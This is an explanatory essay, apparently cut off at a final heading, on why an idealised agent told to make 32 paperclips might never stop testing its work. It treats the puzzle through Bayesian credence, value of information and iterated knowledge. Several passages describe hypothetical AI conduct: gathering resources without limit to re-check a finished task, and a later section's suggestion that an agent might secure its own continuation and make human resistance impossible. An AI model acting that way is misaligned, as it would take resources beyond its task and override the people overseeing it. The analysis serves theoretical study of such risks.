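# Goals that require an agent to know that it knows they are achieved

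## What is the puzzle about an agent that must know its goal is achieved?

A goal can concern the world alone, or it can also concern the agent's own beliefs about the world. A cook's job may be to heat a chicken to 75 degrees, or to make sure that it has reached 75 degrees. If she may not leave the kitchen until she is sure, she may also need to be sure that she is sure, and then to be sure of that, with no natural stopping point. Similar regresses arise in epistemology (the theory of knowledge), logic and the philosophy of mind. They also arise in agent foundations, the theory of how an idealised agent would reason and act, where the example is a machine whose job is to make 32 paperclips.

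The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with very different final goals would often pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. In a footnote, he suggested that even an agent that needs only 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources after making them. This agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it scores each possible outcome of an action by how well the outcome fulfils the goal, weights the scores by the outcomes' probabilities, and takes the action with the highest total. Once it has made the paperclips, it can use spare resources to check that there really are 32 and that all of them meet the specification, and to repair any fault it finds. It can then run a second batch of tests in case the first contained a mistake, and then a third. Each batch is worth much less than the one before but is still worth something,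 so the agent keeps testing and gathering resources for more tests. Bostrom specified that the testing must have no relevant downside for the agent and that no other action may have a higher expected utility.

*A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong written when Bostrom's paper was still recent, quotes the footnote and builds on it. The post is meant as an exercise in which readers have to find the mistake in an argument with an absurd conclusion.

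The argument starts from the thought that the machine can never be fully certain of having made its paperclips. "Certain" here is a matter of credence, the probability that an agent assigns to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone about to roll a fair die has a credence of 1/6 that it will land on four. Suppose that the machine, having bent its last piece of wire, has a credence of 0.9 that the tray holds 32 good paperclips, which is the same as odds of 9 to 1. It has a camera that reports "32 good ones" 99 times in 100 when that is so and once in 100 when it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences in the light of evidence, has the machine multiply its odds by 99 every time the camera gives that report. After one count the odds are 891 to 1, a credence of about 0.9989. After two they are 88,209 to 1, or about 0.99999. After *n* counts the credence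 is

9 × 99ⁿ / (9 × 99ⁿ + 1),

which comes closer to 1 with each count and equals 1 for no finite *n*. (A computer using standard double-precision arithmetic would round the figure up to exactly 1 after eight counts, but that is a limit of its arithmetic and adds nothing to the evidence.) The sum also assumes that the camera's errors are independent. A smudge on the lens could spoil every count in the same way, and then the machine should grow confident more slowly.

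*A Little Puzzle about Termination* at first attributed the agent's failure to reach certainty to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. A reader objected that induction was irrelevant, because a finite amount of information cannot move a Bayesian reasoner from a credence between 0 and 1 to either 0 or 1. Another reader added that a machine told to calculate pi to ten decimal places could not be certain of success either, even though the task involves no induction, because it might have made a mistake. The sentence about induction was later removed, and the argument does not need it, since it requires only that some doubt always remains.

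If the machine can't be fully certain that it has achieved its goal, the obvious fix is to require less certainty. Let G be the claim that the machine has made 32 paperclips. Instead of the goal "achieve G", the machine gets the goal "achieve G with probability p", for some p below 1. This is a threshold goal, which is met when the agent's credence that it has done the task reaches a set value. If p is 0.99, the machine with the camera reaches the threshold after a single count, and the endless tests in Bostrom's footnote seem to be over.

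The machine can be uncertain about its own credence, just as it was about the paperclips. According to the post, it would "never be fully certain of being p certain" of G. It might read its credence from a memory cell that could fail, or the routine that multiplies the odds might have a bug. The machine can investigate these possibilities, but it will again fall a little short of certainty. It doesn't help to apply the repair again and ask only for a credence of 0.99 that its credence in G is at least 0.99. The machine could then be unsure whether it had met *that* condition, "and so on", as the post puts it.

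The machine therefore seems unable to stop, whatever value of p its makers choose, yet ordinary programs stop all the time. A script that finds the prime factors of 60 prints 2, 2, 3 and 5 and ends, without anyone having to settle a question about certainty. A programmer can just as easily write a line that ends the program when a stored number reaches 0.99. The puzzle is to find the mistake in the argument that the machine can never stop.

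*A Little Puzzle about Termination* first appeared in the forum's Discussion area. The author promoted it to the main area, then moved it back after striking out the original framing as misleading, and complained that most people had read far too much into it. Many readers proposed redesigning the machine to have a fixed budget, a capacity for boredom, or a reward for halting early. Others pointed out that an agent able to rewrite its own code might not keep a threshold goal for long. The author agreed, and explained that the goal was far too simple for such an agent and served only as an illustration. That seems right, since the puzzle is about whether an argument is valid, and a better-designed machine would not affect its validity. The author's own answer, printed in a simple letter cipher so that readers could try the puzzle first, is that the machine only has to *be* p certain and need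 not know that it is. One reader likened the demand for such knowledge to belief in a homunculus, a small observer inside the head who does the seeing.

### Three different goals

Much of the argument's appeal comes from how easily it shifts between three goals. The paperclip goal is that 32 good paperclips exist. The threshold goal is that the machine's credence in this, a number inside the machine, reaches p. The knowledge goal is that the machine *knows* that its credence has reached p. The machine can achieve some of these goals without the others, as a few cases show (with p at 0.99).

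| What happens | 32 paperclips exist | Credence is at least 0.99 | Machine knows that it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera breaks before the first count, leaving the credence at 0.9 | Yes | No | No |
| The camera counts one paperclip twice; the machine then correctly checks its own credence | No | Yes | Yes |
| The count is right, but no part of the machine has examined the resulting credence | Yes | Yes | No |
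| The count is right and the machine has correctly checked its own credence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only one of the three goals entails another. Nobody can know a falsehood, so a machine that knows its credence has reached 0.99 must have a credence of at least 0.99. Neither the credence nor the knowledge of it guarantees any paperclips. In the case of the double count, the machine has excellent knowledge of itself but has failed at the only thing its makers cared about.

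The case of the unexamined credence matters most for the puzzle. In a human version offered by a reader of *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, you were certain five minutes ago that the Sun was not about to vanish, but you did not know you were certain until someone brought it up. Perhaps you knew all along and had simply not thought about it, but the example makes it at least plausible that being certain is different from knowing that you are certain. The post gives the machine a threshold goal and then faults it for failing to meet something like the knowledge goal. An answer to the puzzle has to decide whether that is a mistake, or whether an agent really cannot act on the first goal without having the second.

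The post describes a machine that cannot "know with full certainty" that it has succeeded, which combines two standards that philosophers usually keep apart. Full certainty is a credence of 1. Knowledge does not require this on most accounts, because people know many things they could conceivably be mistaken about, such as what they had for breakfast. But knowledge does require more than a firm belief that happens to be true. Suppose that the machine's counter has jammed at 32, and that the tray by luck contains 32 paperclips. The machine is confident and right, but it would have been just as confident with five paperclips in the tray, and hardly any philosopher would say that it knew. Philosophers have long disputed what must be added to true belief to get knowledge, but for the puzzle it is enough that knowledge requires truth and excludes this sort of luck.

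The machine's first difficulty is therefore smaller than it looks, since a machine may know that it has made 32 paperclips without ever reaching a credence of 1. But the puzzle remains, because we can restate its last step in terms of ordinary knowledge. Once the machine's credence has reached 0.99, we can ask whether the machine knows that it has reached 0.99 and, if so, whether it knows that it knows this.

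These questions are about levels of knowledge. Knowing a claim is true is level 1, knowing that one knows it is level 2, and so on. A woman who walks straight to her parked car knows where it is. If a friend asks whether she really knows, and she recalls locking it outside the bakery, she arguably comes to know that she knows. The knowledge goal requires the machine to have level 1 knowledge of the claim "my credence in G is at least 0.99". Any reason for adding this requirement to the threshold goal seems to be an equally good reason for adding level 2, and it is hard to see why it would stop applying at level 3 or level 300.

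### More tests and more levels

The machine therefore faces two kinds of endless task, and the puzzle moves from one to the other without distinguishing them. In Bostrom's footnote, the machine always tests the same claim, that there are 32 paperclips and that they meet the specification, though the tests can differ a good deal. A reader of *A Little Puzzle about Termination* observed that any machine able to recognise paperclips has to tolerate some variation among them. After a few photographs, its main remaining doubt would therefore be whether these objects are what the user had in mind, and a sensible machine would ask. Another reader replied that it would ask and then find something else to do, since there is always some way to become very slightly more confident. Asking the user is one more test of G, and all such tests raise the machine's confidence in the same claim. A threshold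 ends them, at least on paper, because a threshold goal requires nothing more once that confidence reaches 0.99.

The post ends with an endless series of claims, each about the machine's grasp of the one before. The first is G, the second is that the machine's credence in G is at least 0.99, the third is that the machine knows this, and the fourth is that it knows that it knows. More photographs of the tray do not obviously help. They may raise the credence in G from 0.9989 to 0.99999, but a machine with a faulty memory cell could misread the higher figure as easily as the lower. Setting a threshold does not obviously help either, since each threshold adds something else the machine can be unsure about. Bostrom's machine did not have this problem. It kept working because more work still brought a small gain, and nothing in the footnote requires it to know anything about its own state of mind.

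An endless series of levels need not require an endless amount of work, however. One reader suspected that the analysis needed to show that something is probably probably (a hundred times over) true would be almost the same as the analysis for a hundred and one times, so that past a certain point the same evidence would support all the higher levels. This is only a guess, but it points to an unstated premise in the argument of *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, namely that nobody can meet a requirement that leads to an infinite series.

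Philosophers call such a series a regress and distinguish vicious regresses from harmless ones. In a vicious regress, the first step can't be completed until all the others are, so it never is. For example, an office might accept an application only if a permit comes with it, and grant a permit only to people who already hold an earlier permit. That office will never accept an application. A harmless regress can start from any true claim, such as the claim that a tray holds 32 paperclips. It is then true that the claim is true, true that this is true, and so on without end. The paperclips in the tray make the first claim true, and each later claim is true because the one before it is. Both series are infinite, but the application depends on every permit in its series, whereas the claim about the tray doesn't depend on any of the claims that follow from it.

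The machine's levels of knowledge could fit either pattern. Suppose it may not stop until it knows that its credence has reached 0.99, and it cannot know this until it knows that it knows it. Then, like the applicant without a permit, it is stuck, and it will stand over its tray for ever. If it can instead stop as soon as its credence is high enough, it will stop whether there are infinitely many further truths about what it knows or none. The post's "and so on" is compatible with both readings. The fact that ordinary programs halt favours the harmless reading, but perhaps only slightly, because a script that factorises 60 has no credences about its own credences and the machine in the puzzle apparently does.

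## Why might an agent keep testing a task it has finished?

An agent may keep testing finished work even if it wants only that 32 good paperclips exist and places no value on being sure that they do. Bostrom described such an agent in his footnote and returned to it in *Superintelligence* (2014), this time with a goal of a million paperclips. He argued that the AI would have no reason to stop on reaching that number, even if a programmer had chosen it to keep the AI from turning everything within reach into paperclips. The AI can learn whether it has made a million paperclips only from fallible perception, so if it is sensible it will never assign a probability of exactly zero to having failed. Counting the paperclips again, or making more in case some are missing, therefore has a higher expected utility than halting.

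This reply combines two claims, that some doubt always remains and that this doubt is a reason to act. They need separate arguments, because an agent can doubt its work and still have nothing to gain by testing it.

### Why some doubt always remains

Each clean count by the camera multiplied the machine's odds on G, the claim that it has made 32 good paperclips, by 99. For any test result E, the general form of Bayes' rule is:

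odds on G after the test = odds on G before the test × P(E | G) / P(E | not G)

Here P(E | G) is the probability of getting that result from a good batch, and P(E | not G) is the probability of getting it from a bad one. A credence strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to positive, finite odds. If a bad batch could have produced the result, however improbably, the denominator is above zero and the fraction is finite. Multiplying finite odds by any finite number of such fractions gives finite odds, which correspond to a credence below 1.

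The proof assumes that the agent follows Bayes' rule, that it has seen only finitely many results, and that a bad batch had some chance of producing each of them. A designer could drop the last assumption by building the machine to treat its camera as infallible. One clean count would then raise its credence to exactly 1. But Bayes' rule can never lower a credence of 1, so the machine could never conclude that it had miscounted, even if a customer came back with a box of 31.

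### What one more test is worth

Suppose the machine's credence that the batch is good is 0.99. Its test finds an existing fault 90% of the time and never gives a false alarm, and the machine successfully repairs any fault it finds. Of 100,000 such batches, 1,000 would start out faulty. One test of each batch would catch 900 and leave 100, a second would catch 90 and leave 10, and a third would catch 9 and leave 1.

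We can weigh these gains against the testing they require by scoring success as 1 and failure as 0, then subtracting 0.0005 for each test.

| Test | Added chance of success | Chance of success afterwards | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.009 | 0.999 | 0.0085 |
| Second | 0.0009 | 0.9999 | 0.0004 |
| Third | 0.00009 | 0.99999 | −0.00041 |

The machine runs two tests and stops, although it still assigns about one chance in 10,000 to a fault. These figures are forecasts made before any testing, but a machine that does the sum again after each result reaches the same decision. After one clean result its credence in a fault is about 0.00101, so a second test is worth about 0.00091. After two clean results a third test is worth about 0.00009, which is less than it costs. (If a test does find a fault, the machine becomes certain that the batch was bad, because the example rules out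 false alarms, and then certain that the repair has worked. Real tests and repairs would leave some doubt in that case too.)

If testing has no downside, the machine never has a reason to stop while the results stay clean. The *n*th test adds 9/10ⁿ⁺² to the forecast chance of success, which is tiny for large *n* but never zero. One more test would always be slightly better, so no number of tests is best. Together, the tests can add no more than the 0.01 that was missing at the start.

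All of this gain comes from repairs. Suppose the machine has run out of wire and can't mend or replace anything. A clean test would still raise its credence that the batch is good, but testing wouldn't improve the chance of a good batch. Bostrom gives the general principle in another footnote to his 2012 paper. The value of a piece of information is how much more an agent can expect from its best decisions with the information than without it. That value is never negative, since an agent can always ignore what it has learned, and is zero if the information will never affect a decision. Bostrom warned that this model leaves out agents that value knowledge for its own sake and agents whose minds others can read. The machine is neither kind, so its doubt gives it a reason to test only if a test might lead it to do something useful.

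In the million-paperclip case, the AI can always do something useful by making more paperclips. If the order is for *at least* the stated number, making spares may work better than testing. Suppose each paperclip independently has a 0.0003 chance of being defective. The chance that all 32 in a set are good is then about 0.99. If the AI makes 33, the chance that at least 32 are good is about 0.99995, so one spare helps more than two rounds of testing would. If the order is for *exactly* 32, a spare might make the total wrong, and the AI has to go back to counting.

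### Tests that share a blind spot

The tests in the example are independent, so each test is as likely to catch a fault that the previous one missed as it is to catch any other fault. This isn't true of all faults. Suppose the customer ordered 32 large paperclips and the machine misread the order as 32 small ones. It will compare every paperclip with the wrong description, so the batch will pass every test, however good the camera is.

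Suppose the 0.01 chance of a fault consists of a 0.009 chance of an ordinary defect and a 0.001 chance of a misread order. The first three tests now add 0.0081, 0.00081 and 0.000081 to the chance of success, which approaches 0.999 instead of 1. A machine that wrongly assumed its tests were independent would stop after two, as before, and put the chance of a remaining fault at about one in 10,000, when it would really be about 11 in 10,000.

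The machine can detect a misread order only by running a different kind of test, such as asking the customer to confirm the order. If asking would reveal a misreading 90% of the time, it adds 0.0009, slightly more than a second look through the camera. If asking and looking each carry a penalty of 0.0005, the machine should look once, ask the customer, look once more and stop.

Blind spots give an agent less reason to repeat the same test, but if testing has no downside, they lead it to try new and more elaborate kinds of test rather than stop. As John Danaher describes in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom's AI doesn't just recount its paperclips. It also builds a huge computer to clarify its thinking, in case it has failed in some obscure way. That makes sense if its remaining doubts are about its own understanding, since a thousandth photograph of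 the tray wouldn't settle them. It also explains why such an agent might want far more resources than counting paperclips requires.

### Costs and competing goals

The simplest remedy is to penalize the machine for each test, and even a very small penalty works when the tests are independent. The machine runs two tests at a penalty of 0.0005 per test and only seven at one billionth, which is 500,000 times smaller, because each test is worth a tenth as much as the one before.

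The cost of testing, however, gives the machine a reason to stop only if the machine's goal takes that cost into account. Otherwise, the electricity bill, for example, is a cost only to the machine's owner. In *Instrumental divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) argues more generally that a cost is something an agent does not want, so any claim about an agent's costs is also a claim about its desires. His argument is directed at people who expect a superintelligent agent to gather resources because doing so would cost it very little, but it applies equally to anyone who expects such an agent to stop testing because testing is expensive.

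The resources needed for each further test can also fall. Bostrom argued in 2012 that once an agent could build self-copying space probes, extra resources would become easier and easier to obtain, so it might go on adding safeguards indefinitely despite steeply declining returns. In the paperclip example, each test would have to use at most a tenth of the resources of the one before to keep pace with the shrinking gains. This seems unlikely to continue forever if every test uses some energy and the machine's goal counts that energy against it. Making the agent care less about the future would not necessarily help because, as Bostrom pointed out, it would discount the gains from a later project and the value of the resources used by the same factor. A project worth doing before discounting would still be worth doing afterwards.

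Several readers proposed limits of this sort in the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on the chapter of Bostrom's book that contains the million-paperclip case. One suggested limiting the energy an AI may use, and added that the limit would "(somehow)" have to include all activity under its control. Most of the difficulty lies in meeting that condition, since a machine whose limit covers only its own electricity can get a neighbour's computer to do the counting. Another reader proposed a limit on computing cycles. Unlike a charge, a fixed limit ends the testing without making the machine any less inclined to continue. A machine that may run 1,000 free tests and has nothing better to do will run all 1,000, even though the last 998 together add less than 0.0001 to its chance of success.

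A second goal can discourage further testing even without a penalty for it. If the machine also has staplers to fill, recounting paperclips takes time away from filling them, and before long filling staplers is worth more than another recount. Bostrom allowed for this in his footnote, where the agent keeps testing only while it has nothing better to do. Competing goals are probably also the main reason people so rarely behave like his agent. A reader of *Superintelligence 12* cited the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people "satisfice", meaning they accept a good enough solution and move on to the next problem.

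An agent may keep testing a finished task because it has no other problem to move on to. If a machine has three modest tasks, such as making 32 paperclips, filling ten staplers and sharpening a pencil, it will eventually finish them all and have nothing left to do but check the paperclips, the staplers and the pencil. An unlimited task, such as filling as many staplers as possible, would draw it away from the paperclips but would never let it stop working. A goal that conflicts with taking resources, such as leaving the neighbouring wood as it is, would help more, but it would rule out only the tests that harm the wood.

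Bostrom made an exception for AIs whose goals penalise plans with very wide effects on the world, which extends the same idea from one wood to everything else. A reader of *Superintelligence 12* thought the problem could easily be solved by telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without otherwise disturbing the world. The reader argued that an AI that couldn't understand "disturbing" couldn't understand "make ten paperclips" either. This seems too quick, because making paperclips uses wire and electricity and so disturbs the world a little. Somebody has to decide how much disturbance is too much, which is harder than telling whether an object is a paperclip.

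Bostrom also considered an AI that needs only a 95% probability of success. According to Danaher, Bostrom doubted that it would reach 95% in a way that people would find natural. If a quick count would be enough, such an agent gains nothing by building a giant computer, but it also loses nothing if it has no other preferences. Danaher did not know what to make of the argument, because it is hard to say how seriously to take such remote possibilities. His hesitation is reasonable, because an agent may have no reason to avoid an extravagant plan and still be unlikely to choose it.

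### Deadlines

Time limits might seem to be a cleaner solution. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for Sia to hoard resources or develop new technology, because that would delay the milk.

One reply is that Sia would fetch the milk first and convert the planet into a computer afterwards, to confirm that she had fetched it. This is right if she values late milk less than prompt milk but more than no milk. If she finds at five o'clock that she brought cream instead, it is still worth going back, because "as soon as possible" sets no deadline. The phrase does give her a reason to run quick tests, such as looking in the fridge, before slow ones, such as building a planet-sized computer, but she would still have the slow tests left to run after the quick ones.

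The reply weakens Gallow's argument less than it may seem to. He uses the milk example to show that some goals give an agent no reason to hoard resources in some decisions, and this holds for decisions made before the milk arrives. He also proves that whenever two actions differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. This applies to the choice between halting and running another test, so rationality alone does not commit an agent to testing. Gallow adds that the result does not show which desires are likely.

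A fixed deadline changes Sia's position. Suppose the machine's goal is for 32 good paperclips to be on the tray at noon today. At five past twelve it can still photograph the tray and become more confident that it succeeded, but it can't change what was there at noon. The photograph can't affect any decision that matters to the goal, so by Bostrom's principle it has no value. Testing was worthwhile at eleven o'clock, even though the batch was already either good or bad, because the machine could still change what would be on the tray at noon.

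A deadline alone therefore removes the reason to test only if the machine is certain that the deadline has passed. But the argument that no finite evidence can make the machine certain of its paperclips also applies to its clock. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-million chance to its clock being fast and noon still being to come. A third test that was worth 0.00009 before noon is now worth about 0.00000000009. If testing carries no penalty, this is still a reason to test, but adding even a tiny penalty would stop the machine. Even if the machine is certain of the time, testing and halting are equally good by its standards, so its designer should add a small preference for halting.

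A deadline also doesn't discourage testing before it arrives, so if tests carry no penalty, the machine will keep running them until then. The length of time it has therefore matters, and *Superintelligence 12* lists short time horizons among the features that make long-term investment in infrastructure less attractive than getting on with the task. The machine could build little in ten minutes, but with a century it could do most of what Bostrom feared and still finish on time.

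The machine might instead have to make 32 good paperclips every year. It would then have a reason to avoid extreme tests, because seizing the world's resources to check this year's batch could provoke people to resist or set off some disaster, and either might prevent next year's batch. The argument is that after thousands of recounts, these dangers are far more likely than a remaining mistake in the count. This remedy is attractive because the risk to the next batch would deter the machine without the designer having to set any penalties.

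However, the comparison works only for mistakes that recounting can find. Recounting can't reveal that the machine has misread the order, so the chance of failure is still 0.001 after thousands of recounts, and the same misreading would spoil the batch every year. Asking the customer raised the chance of one good batch by 0.0009. For an order that runs for 100 years, it raises the expected number of good batches by 0.09, so the machine should be willing to use 100 times as many resources to find out whether it has misread the order. A repeated goal therefore makes it more worthwhile to investigate a lasting source of error, and a large investigation may need a lot of resources. A repeated goal also extends into the future, and Bostrom argued in 2012 that an agent with such a goal has a reason to make sure that it is still there to pursue it. The machine might leave other people's resources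 alone to avoid human resistance, but if it were powerful enough, it might prefer to make resistance impossible.

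## How does a requirement to know turn into an endless series of requirements?

An agent that wants only paperclips can test its tray forever without needing to know anything about its own knowledge. A requirement to know that one knows must come from something else, which may be a general rule about when one is allowed to act or a goal whose definition mentions the goal itself. Both lead to a demand for *omega knowledge*, which means knowing a claim at every finite level: knowing it, knowing that one knows it, and so on without end.

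### A rule about rules

The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2024), in *Iterated Knowledge*, discusses a person who has drunk two beers and is deciding whether to drive home. She may drive only if she is sober. Suppose she is in fact sober but does not know it. Goldstein argues that she still may not drive, because it would be too risky. He generalises this into a principle called Norm Iteration, where A is any act and *p* any claim:

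If you may do A only if *p* is true, then you may do A only if you know that *p* is true.

The principle turns one rule into another, and then applies to the new rule as well:

1. She may drive only if she is sober.
2. She may drive only if she knows that she is sober.
3. She may drive only if she knows that she knows that she is sober.

Each line implies the next, so the series never ends. She may drive only if she has omega knowledge that she is sober.

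Goldstein's principle also covers the rule "stop only if the task is done", though he does not discuss paperclips. If the machine may stop only if it has made 32 good paperclips (G), then it may stop only if it knows G, only if it knows that it knows G, and so on.

The closest case in Goldstein's own work is the decision to stop investigating a question. Many philosophers think you may stop once you know the answer. *Omega Knowledge Matters*, a companion paper to the book, argues that this is too lenient, using an example from the philosopher Bob Beddor. Mia, a scientist, has done enough experiments to know that a drug makes mice hyperactive, though she is not completely certain. Another laboratory then emails her the data from the most comprehensive study yet. It would be irrational for her to ignore the email, so knowing the answer is not always enough. That seems right, but the email would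 be useful to Mia even if she never thought about her own knowledge, because it contains more evidence about the drug. The example therefore supports further testing more clearly than it supports further levels of knowing that one knows.

Norm Iteration also limits only what an agent *may* do. The driver who doesn't know that she is sober can still turn the key. Likewise, a machine built to halt when its counter reaches 32 will halt, and the principle implies only that it did so without permission. The series can keep an agent from acting only if the agent never acts without permission.

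### Objections to the rule

One objection is that permission depends only on a person's own state of mind. On this view, the driver only has to be justified in believing that she is sober. As *Iterated Knowledge* explains, Norm Iteration applies to this rule too, so she needs omega knowledge that her belief is justified. The series is still endless, but it is now about her mind. A defender of this view can add that people have every level of knowledge of their own mental states, even if they lack it for the outside world.

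The threshold goal in *A Little Puzzle about Termination* also concerns only the machine's internal state. Norm Iteration turns it into roughly the series in the post, so making the rule about the machine's internal state helps only if the machine knows its own credences, knows that it knows them, and so on without end.

Another objection replaces knowledge with justified belief. The driver must be sober, justifiably believe that she is sober, justifiably believe that she justifiably believes it, and so on. This series is also endless, but it is easier to satisfy because a justified belief can be false. A machine whose counter has jammed without warning might be justified at every level in believing it has 32 paperclips when it has only five. It would break the original rule even though it met every requirement added to it.

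A more direct response is to end the series at some level *n*, perhaps without a sharp boundary. Driving drunk is bad, driving sober without knowing it is less bad, and driving without knowing that one knows is less bad still, so perhaps at some level a failure to know isn't bad at all. Alternatively, every missing level is slightly bad, but most are too trivial to make an act impermissible. Goldstein objects to this second version that taking a taxi home after several beers doesn't seem bad at all. Yet if people have omega knowledge of almost nothing, the proposal implies that almost everything they do is slightly bad.

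Goldstein bases his objection to both versions on how people talk. It sounds odd to say "Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, but I don't know whether I know that". If the requirements faded, such remarks should sound better as the levels increased, and Goldstein thinks they don't. The philosopher Matthew Benton has warned that long sentences like these may sound wrong only because they are hard to follow, so Goldstein spreads the levels over a conversation. A speaker gives the date, and a questioner asks how she knows that she knows it. She replies that she has no idea whether she knows that she knows it, and that she was only asked for the date. This still sounds incoherent to him, and he thinks she would have to take back her answer if she admitted such ignorance.

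This is rather weak evidence about when a machine may stop, because it concerns what a speaker can say after someone has raised the question. Goldstein mentions that the number of levels required may depend on the context, particularly on which levels have come up. If so, the series grows only while someone keeps asking, and the machine with the tray may stop if no one is asking.

### More levels without less risk

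Goldstein's reason for Norm Iteration was that acting without knowledge is risky. Bernhard Salow argues in *Iterated Knowledge Isn’t Better Knowledge* that an agent can gain many levels of knowledge without reducing its risk.

In Salow's example, you count the people in a lecture room and get 350, which is exactly right. Your margin for error, the amount by which you could easily have been wrong, is five. You therefore know that there are between 345 and 355 people, and so at most 355. But you don't know that you know this. For all you know, there are 355 and you miscounted by five. Salow assumes that someone who miscounts by five could easily have miscounted by ten, so in that case you would know only that there are between 340 and 360.

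Now a trustworthy oracle tells you that you did not miscount by anything from one to five. The only number left in your range is 350, and if there are 350 people then you do know that there are at most 355. Given enough levels of knowledge about the oracle and about your own counting, you now have many levels of knowledge that there are at most 355. Yet the oracle would have told you exactly the same thing if there had been 356. If you are the fire-safety officer and the limit is 355, you have as much reason to recount as you had before. (Salow also gives a more elaborate version for readers who think the oracle's answer would undermine the original count.)

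The example weakens the case for applying Norm Iteration without limit, but doesn't show that it is false. The danger of driving without knowing that one is sober is a good reason for the first step, but not automatically for the hundredth. Salow concludes instead that if the KK principle is true, meaning that whoever knows something also knows that they know it, then an agent that meets the first requirement to know also meets all the later ones, so the endless series adds nothing to the first.

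### When neither stopping nor continuing is permissible

Norm Iteration can also forbid every option. Suppose a designer writes "stop only if the task is done, and keep working only if it is not". The task is either done or not, so this instruction alone never forbids both options. But under Norm Iteration, the machine may stop only if it has omega knowledge that the task is done, and may continue only if it has omega knowledge that the task is not done. If it has neither kind of omega knowledge, it is forbidden both to stop and to continue.

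Goldstein discusses this problem using a train passenger who sees someone acting suspiciously. Perhaps she may alert the conductor only if it is 10% likely that the person is committing a crime, and may stay silent only if it is less likely than that. He replies that no such pairs of rules exist, and in effect makes silence the default by saying that she may stay silent whenever she lacks omega knowledge that the chance is 10%.

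A machine can comply with Norm Iteration under either default, but its behavior depends heavily on which one it has. If it needs no permission to continue, a machine that never gains omega knowledge of G will work forever. If it needs no permission to stop, it will stop as soon as it lacks omega knowledge that the task is unfinished, which may be before it has bent any wire.

Some rules set a condition that becomes impossible to meet after a single step. Suppose the machine may inspect paperclip 7 only if the paperclip is defective and the machine doesn't know that it is. Norm Iteration then requires the machine to know both that the paperclip is defective and that it doesn't know this. The machine can't know both, because knowing the first would make the second false. Goldstein's example is a research proposal that deserves funding only if a certain claim is true and nobody knows whether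 it is. He considers restricting the principle to claims that someone could know, but rejects the restriction because it might also permit the odd remarks he wants the principle to rule out.

### A goal that mentions itself

The machine can face an endless series even if no rule about permission applies to it. Suppose that its makers, trying to be thorough, define the job as done when there are 32 good paperclips and the machine knows that the job is done. Let X be the claim that the job is done, and write K(X) for "the machine knows that X". The definition is:

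X = G and K(X)

Since X appears on both sides, we can replace the X on the right with its definition. If we assume that an agent who knows two claims together also knows each of them separately, this gives:

X = G and K(G) and K(K(X))

Doing it again gives:

X = G and K(G) and K(K(G)) and K(K(K(X)))

After *n* replacements, the definition requires *n* levels of knowledge of G, plus a term that still contains X. Every replacement leaves such a term, so replacement alone never determines whether the job is done.

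*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) studies an equation of this form for groups of computers. There it describes common knowledge, in which everyone in a group knows a claim, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Halpern and Moses looked for the equation's fixed points, the claims that make its two sides equivalent. The equation for a single agent's goal, the example below and the program after it adapt their method but are not from the paper.

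Suppose the machine inspects its tray under a lamp, and only five situations are possible. In poor light it can't tell 31 paperclips from 32. In fair light it can distinguish them, but it can't tell that the light is better than poor. In good light it can't tell that the light is better than fair. It always recognises perfect light.

| Situation | Paperclips | Light | Situations the machine can't rule out | Levels of knowledge of G |
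|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | Poor | A, B | None |
| B | 32 | Poor | A, B | None |
| C | 32 | Fair | B, C | 1 |
| D | 32 | Good | C, D | 2 |
| E | 32 | Perfect | E | Every level |

The machine knows a claim if the claim is true in every situation the machine can't rule out. In C, it knows that there are 32 paperclips, because there are 32 in both B and C, the only situations it can't rule out. It doesn't know that it knows this, because in B it wouldn't know that there are 32.

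One solution is that X is false everywhere, meaning the job is never done. The machine then can't know X, because nobody can know a falsehood, so "G and K(X)" is also false everywhere and the two sides match. Another solution is that X is true only in E, meaning the job is done only there. In E, the machine has 32 paperclips and can rule out every situation in which X is false, so it knows X. In every other situation, either G is false or the machine can't rule out a situation in which X is false, so the two sides match again.

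This example has no third solution. If the job were done in D, it would have to be done in C as well, because in D the machine can't rule out C. It would then have to be done in B, and finally in A, where there are only 31 paperclips.

"Never" is the *least* fixed point, because it makes X true in the fewest situations, and "only in E" is the *greatest*. The greatest fixed point is always equivalent to omega knowledge of G if we assume that the agent knows whatever follows from what it knows, and that it knows the whole of an infinite list if it knows every item on it. Goldstein also makes the second assumption. Under these assumptions, an agent with omega knowledge of G knows that it has omega knowledge of G, so both parts of the definition hold. Repeated replacement also shows that any solution requires every level of knowledge of G, so no solution can be true in a situation where omega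 knowledge is missing.

There may also be solutions between these two, as Halpern and Moses point out for their own equation. If we add a situation F, which is the same as E except that the tray is blue, and the machine can always tell E and F apart, the equation has four solutions: never, only in E, only in F, and in both. Under "only in F", the job counts as done only if the tray is blue, although the definition doesn't mention colour. So the makers must also choose a solution to finish defining "done".

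### Strict and generous readings

Two ways of working through the equation lead to its two extreme solutions. On the strict reading, the job counts as done in a situation only if we can establish this without first assuming that it is done in any situation. We start with an empty list of situations where the job is done and try to add to it. We can never add the first one, because the definition requires the machine to know that the job is done.

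On the generous reading, the job counts as done unless the definition rules it out. We start with all five situations and remove those that fail. The first round removes A, which has too few paperclips. The second removes B, because in B the machine can't rule out A. The third removes C and the fourth D. A fifth round removes nothing, so only E is left.

Halpern and Moses favoured the greatest fixed point because it fits how people acquire common knowledge. When a father makes an announcement to a group of children, the children enter a single state in which each of them knows what he said and knows that they are all in that state. They do not have to learn infinitely many facts one after another. Similarly, perfect light gives the machine every level of knowledge at once, with no separate work for each.

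Meeting a finite number of the requirements can be enough to meet the whole infinite series. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues explain in *Common knowledge revisited* (1996) that if each agent has only finitely many possible internal states, common knowledge is equivalent to some finite number of levels. Similarly, in the lamp example, the machine has a third level of knowledge of G only in E, so a machine with three levels has them all. Whenever there are finitely many situations, the process must end, because each round that doesn't end it removes at least one situation.

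### A program that never answers

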